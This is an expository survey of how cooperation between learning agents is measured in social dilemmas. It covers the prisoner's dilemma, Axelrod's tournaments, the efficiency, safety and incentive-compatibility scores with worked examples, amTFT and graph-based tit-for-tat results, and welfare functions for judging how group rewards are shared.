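# Measuring cooperation between learning agents: efficiency, incentive compatibility and safety

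## Social dilemmas and the problem of scoring a cooperator

Multi-agent learning is the study of programs, called agents, that learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Each agent observes part of the environment, acts and receives a numerical reward, and it gradually shifts toward the actions that brought more reward. The sum of its rewards over one run of the game is its return. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) sorts these games by how the agents' rewards relate. In a zero-sum game, one agent's gain is another's loss. In a team game, all agents receive the same reward. In a mixed-motive game, each agent has its own reward, and the agents' interests partly overlap and partly conflict.

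Scoring an agent is fairly easy in a zero-sum game, where the winner is better, and in a team, where the shared reward is the score. In mixed-motive games, reward alone is not enough, because an agent may earn a lot either by cooperating well or by exploiting a partner that cooperates. One line of research therefore replaces the single score with three measures: how well a group does when all its members behave alike, how little an agent loses to partners that exploit it, and whether its partners earn more by cooperating with it.

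### The prisoner's dilemma

The standard mixed-motive game has two players and two moves, "cooperate" and "defect", which the players choose without knowing each other's choice. The political scientist Robert Axelrod, in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984), credits it to two scientists at the Rand Corporation, about 1950. With the payoffs that Axelrod used, a player earns:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
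|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | R = 3 (reward) | S = 0 (sucker's payoff) |
| **Player defects** | T = 5 (temptation) | P = 1 (punishment) |

A player scores more by defecting whatever the partner does, getting 5 instead of 3 if the partner cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the partner defects. If both players defect for this reason, each gets 1, although each would have gotten 3 if both had cooperated.

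The payoffs in the table give a player two separate reasons to defect. Greed is the gain from exploiting a cooperator (T > R), and fear is the wish to avoid being exploited (P > S). *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) counts a two-move game as a social dilemma if at least one of these holds, along with three background conditions: R > P, R > S and 2R > T + S. The last condition ensures that steady cooperation earns more than taking turns exploiting each other (6 against 5 in the table). The prisoner's dilemma has both greed and fear. Chicken, with T = 4, R = 3, S = 1 and P = 0, has only greed. Stag Hunt, with R = 4, T = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, has only fear. A player facing a cooperator in Stag Hunt earns less by defecting than by cooperating, so the only reason to defect is to avoid being exploited.

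Repeating the prisoner's dilemma can give players a reason to cooperate, provided they do not know which round is the last. If they do know, neither has a reason to cooperate in that round, so neither has a reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the first. If instead the game continues after each round with probability δ, and the partner responds to a single defection by defecting forever, then cooperating throughout earns 3/(1 − δ) on average. Defecting throughout earns 5 in the first round and 1 in every later round, for an average total of 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperation does at least as well when δ is at least 1/2. Future rounds must matter enough to outweigh the immediate gain from defecting, which is what Axelrod means by the shadow of the future.

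### Policies, best responses and equilibria

A policy is a rule for choosing an agent's action based on what it has observed. Game theorists usually call this a "strategy". In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the agent observes the record of past moves. Five policies recur in the literature. The table shows how each would play six rounds against a scripted partner that cooperates except in rounds three and four, and what both sides would earn.

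| Policy | Rule | Its moves | Its return | Partner's return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | Cooperate in every round | C C C C C C | 12 | 22 |
| Always defect | Defect in every round | D D D D D D | 22 | 2 |
| Tit-for-tat (TFT) | Cooperate first, then copy the partner's last move | C C C D D C | 15 | 15 |
| Grim | Cooperate until the partner defects once, then defect for ever | C C C D D D | 17 | 12 |
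| Win-stay-lose-shift | Cooperate first; repeat the last move if it earned 3 or 5, otherwise switch | C C C D C C | 13 | 18 |

The partner would have earned 18 points against any of the four policies that open with cooperation if it had cooperated in all six rounds. Its lapse raised its score by 4 points against always-cooperate, lowered it by 3 against TFT and by 6 against Grim, and left it unchanged against win-stay-lose-shift. Always-defect has the highest return of the five policies, but only because the scripted partner never reacts to it.

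A best response is the policy that earns an agent the most, given what the others do. Two policies form a Nash equilibrium when each is a best response to the other, so that neither agent can gain by changing policy alone. In the single-round prisoner's dilemma, the only equilibrium is mutual defection. In the repeated game, two agents that always defect are still in equilibrium, but so are two Grim players if δ is at least 1/2, and they cooperate in every round.

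With these payoffs, two TFT players are in Nash equilibrium once δ reaches 2/3, because always cooperating is then a best reply to TFT, and playing TFT earns exactly the same. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, write that the pair is not in equilibrium, since the best reply to TFT is always to cooperate. That is right only for the stricter kind of equilibrium, which also requires best responses after an accidental defection. After one such defection, the two would take turns retaliating for ever, averaging 2.5 points a round. For any δ above 2/3, the player whose turn it is to retaliate would do better to let the defection pass and return to 3 points a round.

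Self-play matches a policy with copies of itself, and cross-play matches it with different policies. (Researchers also use "self-play" to mean training a policy against copies of itself.) In work on partners that share a goal but have never met, cross-play often has a narrower meaning. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Evolving Games* (2025), for example, reserves the term for partners produced by the same algorithm with different random seeds. Work on social dilemmas needs the broad sense, because the partner may be a different kind of agent.

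An agent can look cooperative when matched with a copy of itself and uncooperative when matched with a different agent. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a prisoner's dilemma in which the larger language models always cooperated with their own copies, but all ended up in mutual defection when paired with a smaller model that tended to defect. *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (2026) describes DUOS, a learning method that reciprocates cooperation when it meets a copy of itself. When DUOS meets a simpler learner, it makes that learner more cooperative and then exploits it.

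### When cooperation has to be learned

In the games so far, cooperating is a single action. Leibo and colleagues argue that in real dilemmas it takes many steps, comes in degrees, and happens while each side sees only part of what the other is doing. They propose the sequential social dilemma, a game with many states and low-level actions such as moving and turning, in which "cooperate" and "defect" describe whole policies. Researchers take a set of cooperative policies and a set of defecting ones, play them against each other many times, and average the returns. The average return is R for two cooperators and P for two defectors, while a mixed pair gives S and T. If these four numbers satisfy the inequalities above, the game is a sequential social dilemma.

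In their game Gathering, two players collect apples, worth 1 each, which grow back after a delay. Each player can also fire a beam, and two hits remove the rival for a while. Firing earns no reward itself and is useful only because it leaves the shooter alone with the apples. Agents trained where apples were scarce fired more often than agents trained where they were plentiful. When Leibo and colleagues treated the first group as defectors and the second as cooperators, most of the resulting dilemmas were prisoner's dilemmas. They also found prisoner's dilemmas in a second game, Wolfpack, in which two wolves earn more by catching prey together. Yet giving the agents larger neural networks increased defection in Gathering and reduced it in Wolfpack. A two-by-two payoff table does not show that aiming a beam at a moving rival is harder to learn than picking apples, or that hunting together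 is harder to learn than hunting alone.

The definition extends to larger groups. In Clean-up, a common test game, apples grow only if someone spends time cleaning a river, but everyone can pick them. Du and colleagues compare the average payoffs of cooperators and defectors as the number of cooperators changes. Fear is present if defectors do better than cooperators when there are few cooperators, and greed is present if they do better when there are many.

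Lerer and Peysakhovich instead obtain cooperators and defectors by changing the reward while keeping the environment the same. They train the cooperative policy, C, by giving each agent the sum of both agents' rewards, and the defecting policy, D, by giving each agent only its own. In their game Coins, two players, each with their own colour, collect coins of both colours on a five-by-five board. A player gains 1 for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2. Taking the partner's coin therefore raises an agent's own reward by 1 and lowers the sum by 1. In 100 training runs, agents trained on summed rewards learned to take only coins of their own colour, and agents trained on individual rewards learned to take every coin. Their second game, the Pong Player's Dilemma, is a version of the Atari game Pong in which a player gains 1 for scoring a point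 and loses 2 for conceding one. In this game, the C agents learned to hit the ball gently back and forth.

When C and D then met in a tournament, the average returns had the shape of a prisoner's dilemma in both games:

| Game | T (D against C) | R (C against C) | P (D against D) | S (C against D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coins | 109 | 68 | 2 | −56 |
| Pong Player's Dilemma | 13 | −1 | −7 | −26 |

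Training does not guarantee that either label is accurate. Training on summed rewards effectively lets one controller run both players, so C has never had to deal with a partner whose interests differ. *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (2026) similarly warns that when a single optimiser writes programs for a whole group, their cooperation is a joint plan that self-interested agents would not necessarily follow.

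Training each agent on its own reward usually produces defectors. Lerer and Peysakhovich tested this in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, using agents that remembered one round, a start from mutual cooperation and a 5% chance of stopping after each round. Cooperation emerged reliably only when they changed the payoffs so that cooperating was the better move whatever the other agent did. But Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, trained self-interested agents against a varied set of partners and found that the agents could learn to cooperate. Researchers who want a defector to test against should therefore check what selfish training has produced before calling it D.

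### Why neither reward nor rank will do

The Coins results show the problem with scoring an agent by its own return. D earns 109 against C, far more than the 68 that C earns with another C, but only 2 against another D. D's policy is the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the partner. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (2017) concludes that no single number can adequately track a system of agents with mixed incentives. Adding up everyone's return does not solve this problem. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) points out that a total can hide severe inequality.

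A natural remedy is to have each policy play many partners and then rank the policies, as Axelrod did in two computer tournaments around 1980. The first had 14 submitted programs plus one that moved at random. Each program played 200 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against every other program and a copy of itself, and the highest total score won. The second had 63 programs and matches of unannounced length, and TFT won both tournaments.

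How much that victory proves depends on how winning is defined. *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* (Rapoport, Seale and Colman, 2015) rescored the first tournament by matches won, and TFT fell from first place to last, with no wins. Across the 15 programs, the rankings by wins and by points were essentially unrelated (a correlation of −0.10). TFT defects only in reply to a defection, so it can never exploit a partner more often than the partner has exploited it, and the best it can do in a match is draw. Always-defect can never lose a match, because it earns at least as much as its partner in every round. Counting wins would therefore favour always-defect, even though everyone does badly when all players adopt it.

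Ranking by points is the better choice, but a policy's rank still depends on the tournament's entrants and format. In a field of unconditional cooperators, always-defect would come first with 5 points a round. Rapoport and colleagues note that two weak programs in Axelrod's first tournament, which he called kingmakers, largely determined the order of the top eight. They also used the recorded scores to simulate a two-stage competition, with three groups of five and a final, for all 756,756 ways of drawing the groups. TFT won 11% of the time, and another program won 30%.

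The second tournament's result has held up better, within limits. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, ran the surviving code 25,000 times, and TFT won about 63% of the runs. When they enlarged the field to 272 programs, the highest-ranked original entry came 16th, and it was not TFT. A rank therefore measures how a policy did against a particular field, not how well it cooperates.

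### Axelrod's four properties

Axelrod's explanation of the tournament rankings has lasted better than the rankings themselves. Successful programs tended to be nice (never the first to defect), provokable (quick to answer a defection), forgiving (able to resume cooperation afterwards) and clear (easy for a partner to recognise and adapt to). Always-cooperate is nice but not provokable, while Grim is nice and provokable but not forgiving.

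Lerer and Peysakhovich defined an agent as solving a social dilemma if it has these properties. A learned policy is a neural network, and nobody can tell from its weights whether it is nice or provokable, so they had to look for the properties in its results. They replaced the open tournament with a few fixed pairings: the policy with its own copy, the policy against D, and a comparison of what a partner earns by playing C or D against it. Forgiveness shows up only indirectly in these results, for instance when two copies recover from a mistake and so earn more together. Clarity is even harder to detect, because C and D are fixed policies and neither depends on inferring what its partner is doing.

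## The three measures and how they are computed

To turn fixed pairings into scores, let S₁(X, Y) be the average return of player 1, and S₂(X, Y) that of player 2, when player 1 uses policy X and player 2 uses policy Y. C and D are the reference policies. Lerer and Peysakhovich then score a policy X with three formulas:

| Measure | Name in the paper | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | SelfMatch(X) | S₁(X, X) |
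| Safety | Safety(X) | S₁(X, D) − S₁(D, D) |
| Incentive compatibility (IC) | IncentC(X) | S₂(X, C) − S₂(X, D) |

The efficiency score of a policy X is what a player using X earns when its partner also uses X. The safety score is what X earns against a defector minus what defecting would earn, so a score of −10 means that X earned 10 points less than defection would have. The incentive compatibility (IC) score is based on the partner's return, and is positive when a partner earns more by always cooperating with X than by always defecting against it.

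Scoring a policy X requires four pairings: X with itself, X with C, X with D, and D with D. The formulas don't include what X earns against C. In Coins, D earns 109 points against C, but this doesn't affect D's scores. Only C's −56 points from that match count, and they lower D's IC score.

### Ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma

For example, in ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with Axelrod's payoffs, two defectors each earn 1 point a round. S₁(D, D) is therefore 10, which is the number subtracted in every safety score.

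| Policy | Efficiency (per player) | Safety | IC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 10 × 3 = 30 | 0 − 10 = −10 | 30 − 50 = −20 |
| Always defect | 10 × 1 = 10 | 10 − 10 = 0 | 0 − 10 = −10 |
| Tit-for-tat (TFT) | 10 × 3 = 30 | 9 − 10 = −1 | 30 − 14 = 16 |
| Grim | 10 × 3 = 30 | 9 − 10 = −1 | 30 − 14 = 16 |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | 10 × 3 = 30 | 5 − 10 = −5 | 30 − 30 = 0 |

TFT earns 0 in its first round against a defector and 1 in each of the other nine, for a total of 9. The defector earns 5 in the first round and 1 in each of the others, for a total of 14, while a partner that always cooperated would have earned 30. Win-stay-lose-shift does worse because it treats both 0 and 1 as losses, so it switches between cooperating and defecting every round. Over ten rounds it cooperates five times and defects five times, so the defector earns 5 × 5 + 5 × 1 = 30, the same as a cooperator would.

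The safety score of always-cooperate and the IC score of always-defect are both −10. Both scores compare a cooperator facing a defector with a defector facing a defector. They must therefore be equal in any symmetric game, so comparing them is a quick way to check published results.

Scores can also depend on the length of the match. Over n rounds, TFT's safety score stays at −1, because it loses only in the opening round. Its IC score is 3n − (5 + n − 1), or 2n − 4, which is −2 for one round, 0 for two rounds and 196 for a hundred. The score rises because a longer match gives TFT more rounds to punish a partner for defecting. An IC score is therefore hard to interpret without the length of the match.

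### Larger groups and a common scale

Le Gléau, Lemlouma and colleagues (2022), in *Tackling Asymmetric and Circular Sequential Social Dilemmas with Reinforcement Learning*, extended the formulas to N players. Write Gᵢ(X₁, …, X_N) for the total reward of player i over T steps when each player j uses policy Xⱼ. The scores of a policy π are then averages, over many runs, of:

- Efficiency: [G₁(π, …, π) + … + G_N(π, …, π)] / T
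- Safety: [G₁(π, D, …, D) − G₁(D, D, …, D)] / T
- IC: [G₁(C, π, …, π) − G₁(D, π, …, π)] / T

Safety is now measured with one user of the policy among N − 1 defectors, and IC with one outsider among N − 1 users of the policy. Dividing by T turns totals into rates per step, which removes the most basic effect of match length. Efficiency is a sum over the whole group, while safety and IC concern a single player. In a four-player game, an efficiency of 60 is therefore 15 per player, which is the number to compare with the other two scores.

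Scores still can't be compared between games, because multiplying every reward by ten multiplies every score by ten. They may not be comparable even between versions of the same game. Lerer and Peysakhovich first ran Coins on a five-by-five board and later on an eight-by-eight one, and they warned that the payoffs were not directly comparable. *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (2024) uses a three-by-three board for the Coin Game and a penalty of 3 instead of 2, so each stolen coin lowers the joint total by 2 instead of 1.

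The usual remedy is to divide by what the reference policies earn. Le Gléau, Marjou and colleagues, in *Towards Circular and Asymmetric Cooperation in a Multi-player Graph-based Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma*, did this for a prisoner's dilemma in which a network fixes who is able to help whom, and how much. Write V(X; Y) for the return of one player using X while all the others use Y, and W(X) for the group's total when everyone uses X. Their normalised scores are:

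- Efficiency: [W(π) − W(D)] / [W(C) − W(D)]
- Safety: [V(π; D) − V(D; D)] / [V(D; D) − V(C; D)]
- IC: [V(C; π) − V(D; π)] / [V(C; C) − V(D; D)]

Efficiency is now 0 for a group of defectors and 1 for a group of cooperators. Safety is 0 for a defector and −1 for an unconditional cooperator. The divisor for IC is what each player gains when the whole group moves from defection to cooperation. For TFT in the ten-round game, the three scores are:

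- Efficiency: (30 − 10) / (30 − 10) = 1
- Safety: (9 − 10) / (10 − 0) = −0.1
- IC: (30 − 14) / (30 − 10) = 0.8

Always-cooperate scores 1 for efficiency and −1 for both safety and incentive compatibility (IC) on the same scale. Normalising removes the units, but the scores can still depend on the length of the match. Over n rounds, tit-for-tat has a safety score of −1/n and an IC score of 1 − 2/n, so as n grows it approaches a perfect result of 1 for efficiency, 0 for safety and 1 for IC.

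In this game the safety score can never be positive, because any cooperation with a defector lowers the agent's own payoff. The score can be positive when policies are learned, because D is then whatever policy selfish training produced, and another policy may do better against D than D does.

*M3-BENCH* (2026), a benchmark for language-model agents in mixed-motive games, measures efficiency on a similar but reversed scale. Its efficiency gap is the difference between the best attainable total and the group's total, divided by the difference between the best attainable total and a reference baseline. If the baseline is mutual defection, the gap is 1 minus the normalised efficiency score.

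### Speed and forgiveness

TFT and Grim have identical rows in the ten-round table, although TFT resumes cooperation once its opponent does and Grim never cooperates again after a defection. The three measures don't capture this difference because neither C nor D ever changes its behaviour. Le Gléau and colleagues added two measures that track the group over time.

Speed measures how soon a group gets to its best level of cooperation. Let U(t) be the normalised efficiency at step t and U_max its highest value. Speed is the average of U(t) over the first τ steps, divided by U_max. A group that cooperates fully from the start has a speed of 1, so ordinary TFT always scores 1 with copies of itself. The measure is useful for graded versions of TFT, where cooperation is a number between 0 and 1 and players may begin at 0. In the version that Le Gléau and colleagues studied, a player moves part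 of the way from its own last level of cooperation toward a level slightly more generous than its partner's. When a circle of such players starts from 0, cooperation after t steps is 1 − Qᵗ, where Q depends on how slowly the players adjust and how generous they are. One pair of settings from their simulations gives a Q of 0.72, so cooperation reaches 0.28 after one step, 0.81 after five and 0.96 after ten. In a pure circle the group's total rises in proportion to cooperation, so U(t) follows the same curve, and the speed over the first ten steps is about 0.69.

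The forgiveness measure uses a "repentant defector", a partner that defects for a while and then cooperates for the rest of the match. The score is the group's normalised efficiency averaged over the steps after the partner starts cooperating. Suppose the partner defects in the first five of ten rounds, and the two players together earn 2 per round if both defect, 5 if only one does and 6 if both cooperate. TFT still retaliates in round six, which counts as (5 − 2) / (6 − 2) = 0.75, and cooperates from round seven, so each later round counts as 1. The average over the last five rounds is 0.95.

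Grim and always-defect both defect in all five of those rounds and score 0.75. They never forgive, yet they get three-quarters of the maximum because the measure uses the players' combined payoff, and in this game one player exploiting another produces nearly as much in total as two players cooperating. Win-stay-lose-shift also scores 0.75, but it would score 1 if the partner had repented after four rounds instead of five, because its alternating moves would then have brought it back to cooperation at the right moment. At least in the two-player game, the measure is therefore a crude way to tell forgiving policies from unforgiving ones.

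Two recent papers on language models define forgiveness by the agent's moves instead of the group's earnings, but their definitions differ. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) defines it as the chance that an agent cooperates right after its partner has defected, so TFT would score 0. *M3-BENCH* defines it as the chance that an agent cooperates when its partner has just returned to cooperation after a defection, so TFT would score 1 and Grim 0. The second definition is much closer to what Axelrod meant by the word. Readers who see a "forgiveness rate" in a results table have to check which definition it uses.

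### Approximate Markov tit-for-tat

Lerer and Peysakhovich devised their three formulas to test approximate Markov tit-for-tat (amTFT), a policy that adapts TFT to games in which cooperating takes many small actions. TFT copies the partner's last move, which makes no sense in Coins, where that move may have been a step to the left. amTFT instead evaluates each of the partner's actions by how much the partner could expect to gain from it.

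The agent starts the match with two trained policies, C and D, and plays C first. At every step it checks whether the partner did what C would have done in the partner's place. If not, the agent estimates how much more the partner can expect to earn from its action than from the one C would have taken, and adds that amount to a running debit. Once the debit passes a threshold, the agent plays D long enough for the partner to lose what it had gained, then returns to C.

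In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, a player gains 5 − 3 = 2 points by defecting on a cooperator, and loses 3 − 1 = 2 points when a round of mutual defection replaces one of mutual cooperation. One round of punishment therefore cancels the gain from defecting, and this is roughly how tit-for-tat (TFT) punishes.

Lerer and Peysakhovich proved that the partner's best response is to cooperate while the agent is cooperating, provided that mutual cooperation is worth more than mutual defection from every state of the game, by a margin larger than d*/δ. Here d* is the most a partner can gain from a single deviation, and δ is the weight it gives to the next step relative to the present one. The proof also assumes that D is the best reply to an agent that is punishing, and that the agent knows the true value of every action, which a real agent has to estimate.

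To make these estimates, Lerer and Peysakhovich had the agent simulate many continuations of the game from the current state, which is slow. A neural network that predicts values would be faster, but even a small bias in its predictions accumulates in the running debit. Cooperators in Coins also never take each other's coins, so their matches provide no training data on the actions the network must evaluate. Such a network worked in Coins only after extra training in which the learner mixed cooperative, selfish and random play, and even then it maintained cooperation less efficiently than simulation did.

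### The results in Coins and Pong

Lerer and Peysakhovich ran 1,000 matches of fixed length for every pair of policies. They compared amTFT with C, D and their own version of Grim, which switches permanently to D as soon as the partner takes any action that C would not have taken. The scores below come from the average returns they published for each pairing.

| Policy | Coins: efficiency | Coins: safety | Coins: IC | Pong: efficiency | Pong: safety | Pong: IC |
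|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 68 | −58 | −41 | −1 | −19 | −14 |
| D | 2 | 0 | −58 | −7 | 0 | −19 |
| amTFT | 63 | −16 | 33 | −2 | −4 | 0 |
| Grim | 2 | 0 | −59 | −7 | 0 | −15 |

In Coins, amTFT earns almost as much with a copy of itself as pure cooperation does, and it is the only policy of the four with a positive IC score. A partner earns 65 by cooperating with it and 32 by defecting. A defector earns only 2 against another defector, but it does better against amTFT because amTFT returns to C after each punishment and the defector can exploit it again. amTFT earns −14 against a defector, where D would have earned 2.

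Grim, which tied with TFT in the ten-round game, scores nearly the same as D here. Two Grim players earn 2 each, as if both had defected from the start. Grim follows essentially the same rule as before, but cooperating is no longer a single unmistakable move. Two networks from different training runs may both leave the other's coins alone and still differ over whether to go up or left on the way to their own. Grim treats the first such difference as defection. It does the same against a real cooperator and earns 109, exactly as D does. amTFT tolerates these differences because a harmless detour brings the partner little or no gain, and the threshold absorbs small errors in the estimate.

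The Pong figures for amTFT are less settled. Lerer and Peysakhovich's summary table gives it a safety score of −1 and an IC score of 2.5, but the match returns in their appendix give −4 and 0, a gap too large to be explained by rounding. *Consequentialist conditional cooperation in social dilemmas with imperfect information* (Peysakhovich and Lerer, 2017) later reused the trained Pong agents and the three formulas, and reported amTFT scores of −1.6 for efficiency, −5.2 for safety and 2.6 for IC. The safety score is closer to the appendix figure, and the IC score is closer to the one in the summary table. amTFT therefore probably does give its partner a modest incentive to cooperate in Pong, and loses about 4 or 5 points to a defector.

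Those numbers are much smaller than the scores in Coins, mostly because the units differ. On the normalised scale, amTFT scores 0.92 for efficiency, −0.28 for safety and 0.50 for incentive compatibility in Coins. The corresponding scores in Pong, using the later figures, are 0.73, −0.28 and 0.44. In both games, amTFT loses a little over a quarter of what an unconditional cooperator would lose to a defector.

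The later paper also pitted amTFT against a much cheaper rule, consequentialist conditional cooperation (CCC). A CCC agent ignores the partner's actions and watches only its own accumulated reward. It plays C while that reward stays above a threshold, set between what a cooperator earns with another cooperator and what it earns with a defector, and it plays D otherwise. In ordinary Pong, CCC did at least as well as amTFT on all three measures, with scores of 0, −4.6 and 3.3. Peysakhovich and Lerer then changed the penalty. Instead of losing 2 for every point conceded, a player lost 20 with probability one in ten. The average loss is the same, but an unlucky cooperator and the victim of a defector are now hard to tell apart. In matches of 1,000 steps, the scores came out as follows:

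| Policy in risky Pong | Efficiency | Safety | IC |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | −0.7 | −23.6 | −12.8 |
| D | −5.8 | 0 | −22.6 |
| CCC | −0.2 | −12.2 | −5.7 |
| amTFT | −3.6 | −3.1 | 2.5 |

A partner of CCC now did better by defecting. This doesn't contradict Peysakhovich and Lerer's proof that a partner gains nothing in the long run by defecting against CCC, because a thousand steps were too few for the proof to apply, just as a single round was too few for TFT. The scores describe a policy in a match of a given length, so a theorem about long-run play cannot replace them.

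The switching rule in amTFT is built by hand. *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2019) replaced it with a learned one by training "imitator" agents to match the social effect of another agent's behaviour, and used Coins to check that the result resembled TFT. Later papers have tended to report results for the same kinds of pairings without calculating the three scores. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025), for instance, reports the average reward for every pairing among a trained language model, an always-cooperate agent, an always-defect agent and a model prompted to play something like TFT. Readers can compute the three scores from such a table by subtraction. Besides testing fixed partners, Lerer and Peysakhovich retrained a selfish learner against amTFT, which bears on whether the IC score captures the right incentive.

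### Cooperation in a circle

All of these tests had two players, and every form of TFT relies on being able to repay the player who helped. Le Gléau and colleagues designed a game, Collect, in which they could remove that ability. Four agents each move around their own room, picking up coins in four colours, one for each agent. The agent of a coin's colour gains 2 when anyone picks it up. An agent that helps another by picking up its coin loses 1.

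The experimenters decide which colours appear in which room. In the "bilateral" layout, the agents form two pairs, and each agent's room holds only its partner's coins. In the "circular" layout, agent 1's room holds agent 2's coins, agent 2's holds agent 3's, agent 3's holds agent 4's, and agent 4's holds agent 1's. Everyone can still be better off if all cooperate, but no agent can return a favour directly. Agent 1 can help agent 2, for example, but agent 2 can help only agent 3.

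An ordinary TFT agent in the circle stops helping because the agent it helps gives nothing back. Graph-based TFT instead keeps a map of who can help whom and who has been helping lately, and it lowers the entries for agents that receive more than they give. It treats cooperation as a flow through this network and searches for the largest flow that leaves the agent, passes through others and returns to it. The agent then helps whoever is next along that route. If an agent in the circle defects, the route breaks and the help stops.

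Both kinds of TFT choose among policies that Le Gléau and colleagues trained beforehand. Each policy's training reward included the rewards of the agents it was supposed to help. For comparison, the researchers also ran a purely selfish learner and an unconditional cooperator. The scores are averages over five runs of 500 steps, multiplied by 100.

| Policy | Pairs: efficiency | Pairs: safety | Pairs: IC | Circle: efficiency | Circle: safety | Circle: IC |
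|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 2.5 ± 0.5 | 0.3 ± 0.7 | −15.7 ± 2.4 | 2.1 ± 0.5 | −1.0 ± 0.5 | −15.5 ± 1.8 |
| Ordinary TFT | 64.1 ± 5.2 | −1.6 ± 1.3 | 12.5 ± 2.5 | 5.8 ± 0.9 | −1.2 ± 1.0 | −18.0 ± 2.9 |
| Graph-based TFT | 67.1 ± 8.0 | −1.2 ± 1.4 | 16.8 ± 3.1 | 65.3 ± 1.4 | −0.4 ± 0.5 | 18.8 ± 4.1 |
| Unconditional cooperator | 67.8 ± 2.4 | −15.2 ± 0.5 | −17.8 ± 8.4 | 67.8 ± 2.4 | −15.2 ± 0.5 | −17.8 ± 8.4 |

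In pairs, the two kinds of TFT do about equally well. In the circle, ordinary TFT drops from 64.1 to 5.8, barely above the selfish learner, while the graph-based version stays at 65.3. Ordinary TFT's IC score also falls, from 12.5 to −18.0, because a partner that cooperates with such a group loses reward by helping and gets no help in return.

The size of these numbers follows from the rules of the game. Each act of help adds 2 − 1 = 1 to the group's total, so an efficiency of 67.8 (0.678 before multiplying by 100) means about 0.68 acts of help per step, or 0.17 per agent. An agent that helps at this rate and gets nothing back should lose about 17 on the table's scale, which is near the −15.2 of the unconditional cooperator among defectors. The most a partner could gain by cooperating instead of defecting is also about 17, because it loses 17 by helping and receives 34, while a defector would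 receive nothing. Graph-based TFT, at 16.8 and 18.8, reaches this maximum within the margin of error.

The selfish learner's safety score shows how large the error is. For this policy, the formula subtracts the return of a defector among defectors from itself, so the true value is zero. The measured values were 0.3 and −1.0. An error of about one point does not matter when comparing 65.3 with 5.8. However, the safety scores of the two kinds of TFT range from −1.6 to −0.4, so the two cannot be ranked, and neither can be distinguished from plain defection. The equality noted in the ten-round game holds better here. The unconditional cooperator's safety score (−15.2) should equal the selfish learner's IC scores (−15.7 and −15.5), and they differ by at most 0.5.

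Le Gléau and colleagues also tried several settings of the tit-for-tat (TFT) rule and tested how much the agent depends on knowing who is cooperating. When they supplied that information in the circle, one version of graph-based TFT scored 64.9 for efficiency, 0.3 for safety and 14.5 for IC. When the agent had to infer it from the other agents' moves, efficiency fell only to 57.9, but safety fell to −14.1 and IC to −16.0. An agent that cannot detect defection keeps helping defectors, and this one scored almost as badly on safety and IC as the unconditional cooperator.

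## Efficiency: how much the group earns and how it is shared

Every efficiency score so far, whether in Coins, Pong or Collect, adds up rewards. Economists call such a sum utilitarian welfare, and papers on learning agents call it the utilitarian metric, the collective return or simply efficiency. For N agents with returns R₁, …, R_N over T steps, *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* gives it as

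U = (R₁ + … + R_N) / T

averaged over many runs. This is the same formula as Le Gléau and colleagues' efficiency score for N players, although the paper's text describes U as an average over players.

### The sum and its rivals

In economics, "efficient" usually means Pareto efficient, which is a weaker condition. An outcome is Pareto efficient if no other outcome makes one player better off without making another worse off. In the prisoner's dilemma with Axelrod's payoffs, mutual cooperation (3, 3) is Pareto efficient, but so is exploitation (5, 0), because any change that helps the player with 0 hurts the player with 5. Only mutual defection is not Pareto efficient. The outcome with the highest total is always Pareto efficient, but an outcome with a low total and a very uneven split can be too.

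Choosing among Pareto-efficient outcomes requires a welfare function, which combines the players' returns into a single number. One option is to add the returns. The egalitarian function uses only the lowest return, following the philosopher John Rawls in giving priority to the worst-off. The Nash function multiplies the players' gains over what each would get if cooperation failed.

*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) compares these rules on a lopsided version of the game Bach or Stravinsky. Two players want to go to a concert together but prefer different composers, and both get 0 if they go to different concerts. They can also choose the concert by tossing a coin that both can see.

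| Outcome | Player 1 | Player 2 | Sum | Lowest return | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose Bach | 4 | 1 | **5** | 1 | 4 |
| Both choose Stravinsky | 2 | 2 | 4 | **2** | 4 |
| Coin toss (average) | 3 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 | **4.5** |

All three outcomes are Pareto efficient, and each is best under a different rule. The rules disagree because the payoffs are lopsided. If the two concerts paid (3, 2) and (2, 3), the coin toss would be best or tied for best under every rule that treats the players alike. No such rule would pick (1, 11) over (15, 10), although both may be Pareto efficient.

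### Changing the units

Multiplying player 2's rewards in this game by ten gives neither player a reason to act differently, because each still ranks its own options as before. But it reverses how both the sum and the egalitarian rule rank Bach and Stravinsky. The sum is now 14 for Bach and 22 for Stravinsky, so it favours Stravinsky. The lowest return is now 4 for Bach and 2 for Stravinsky, so the egalitarian rule favours Bach. The coin toss still has the highest product, because all the products grow tenfold.

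Stastny and colleagues list which properties four common welfare functions have. The fourth, the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, gives each player the same fraction of the most it could gain. In the concert game it also selects the coin toss, which gives each player three-quarters of its maximum.

| Property | Sum | Egalitarian | Nash | Kalai–Smorodinsky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its best outcome is Pareto efficient | yes | yes | yes | yes |
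| Treats players alike | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Unaffected by a change in one player's units | no | no | yes | yes |
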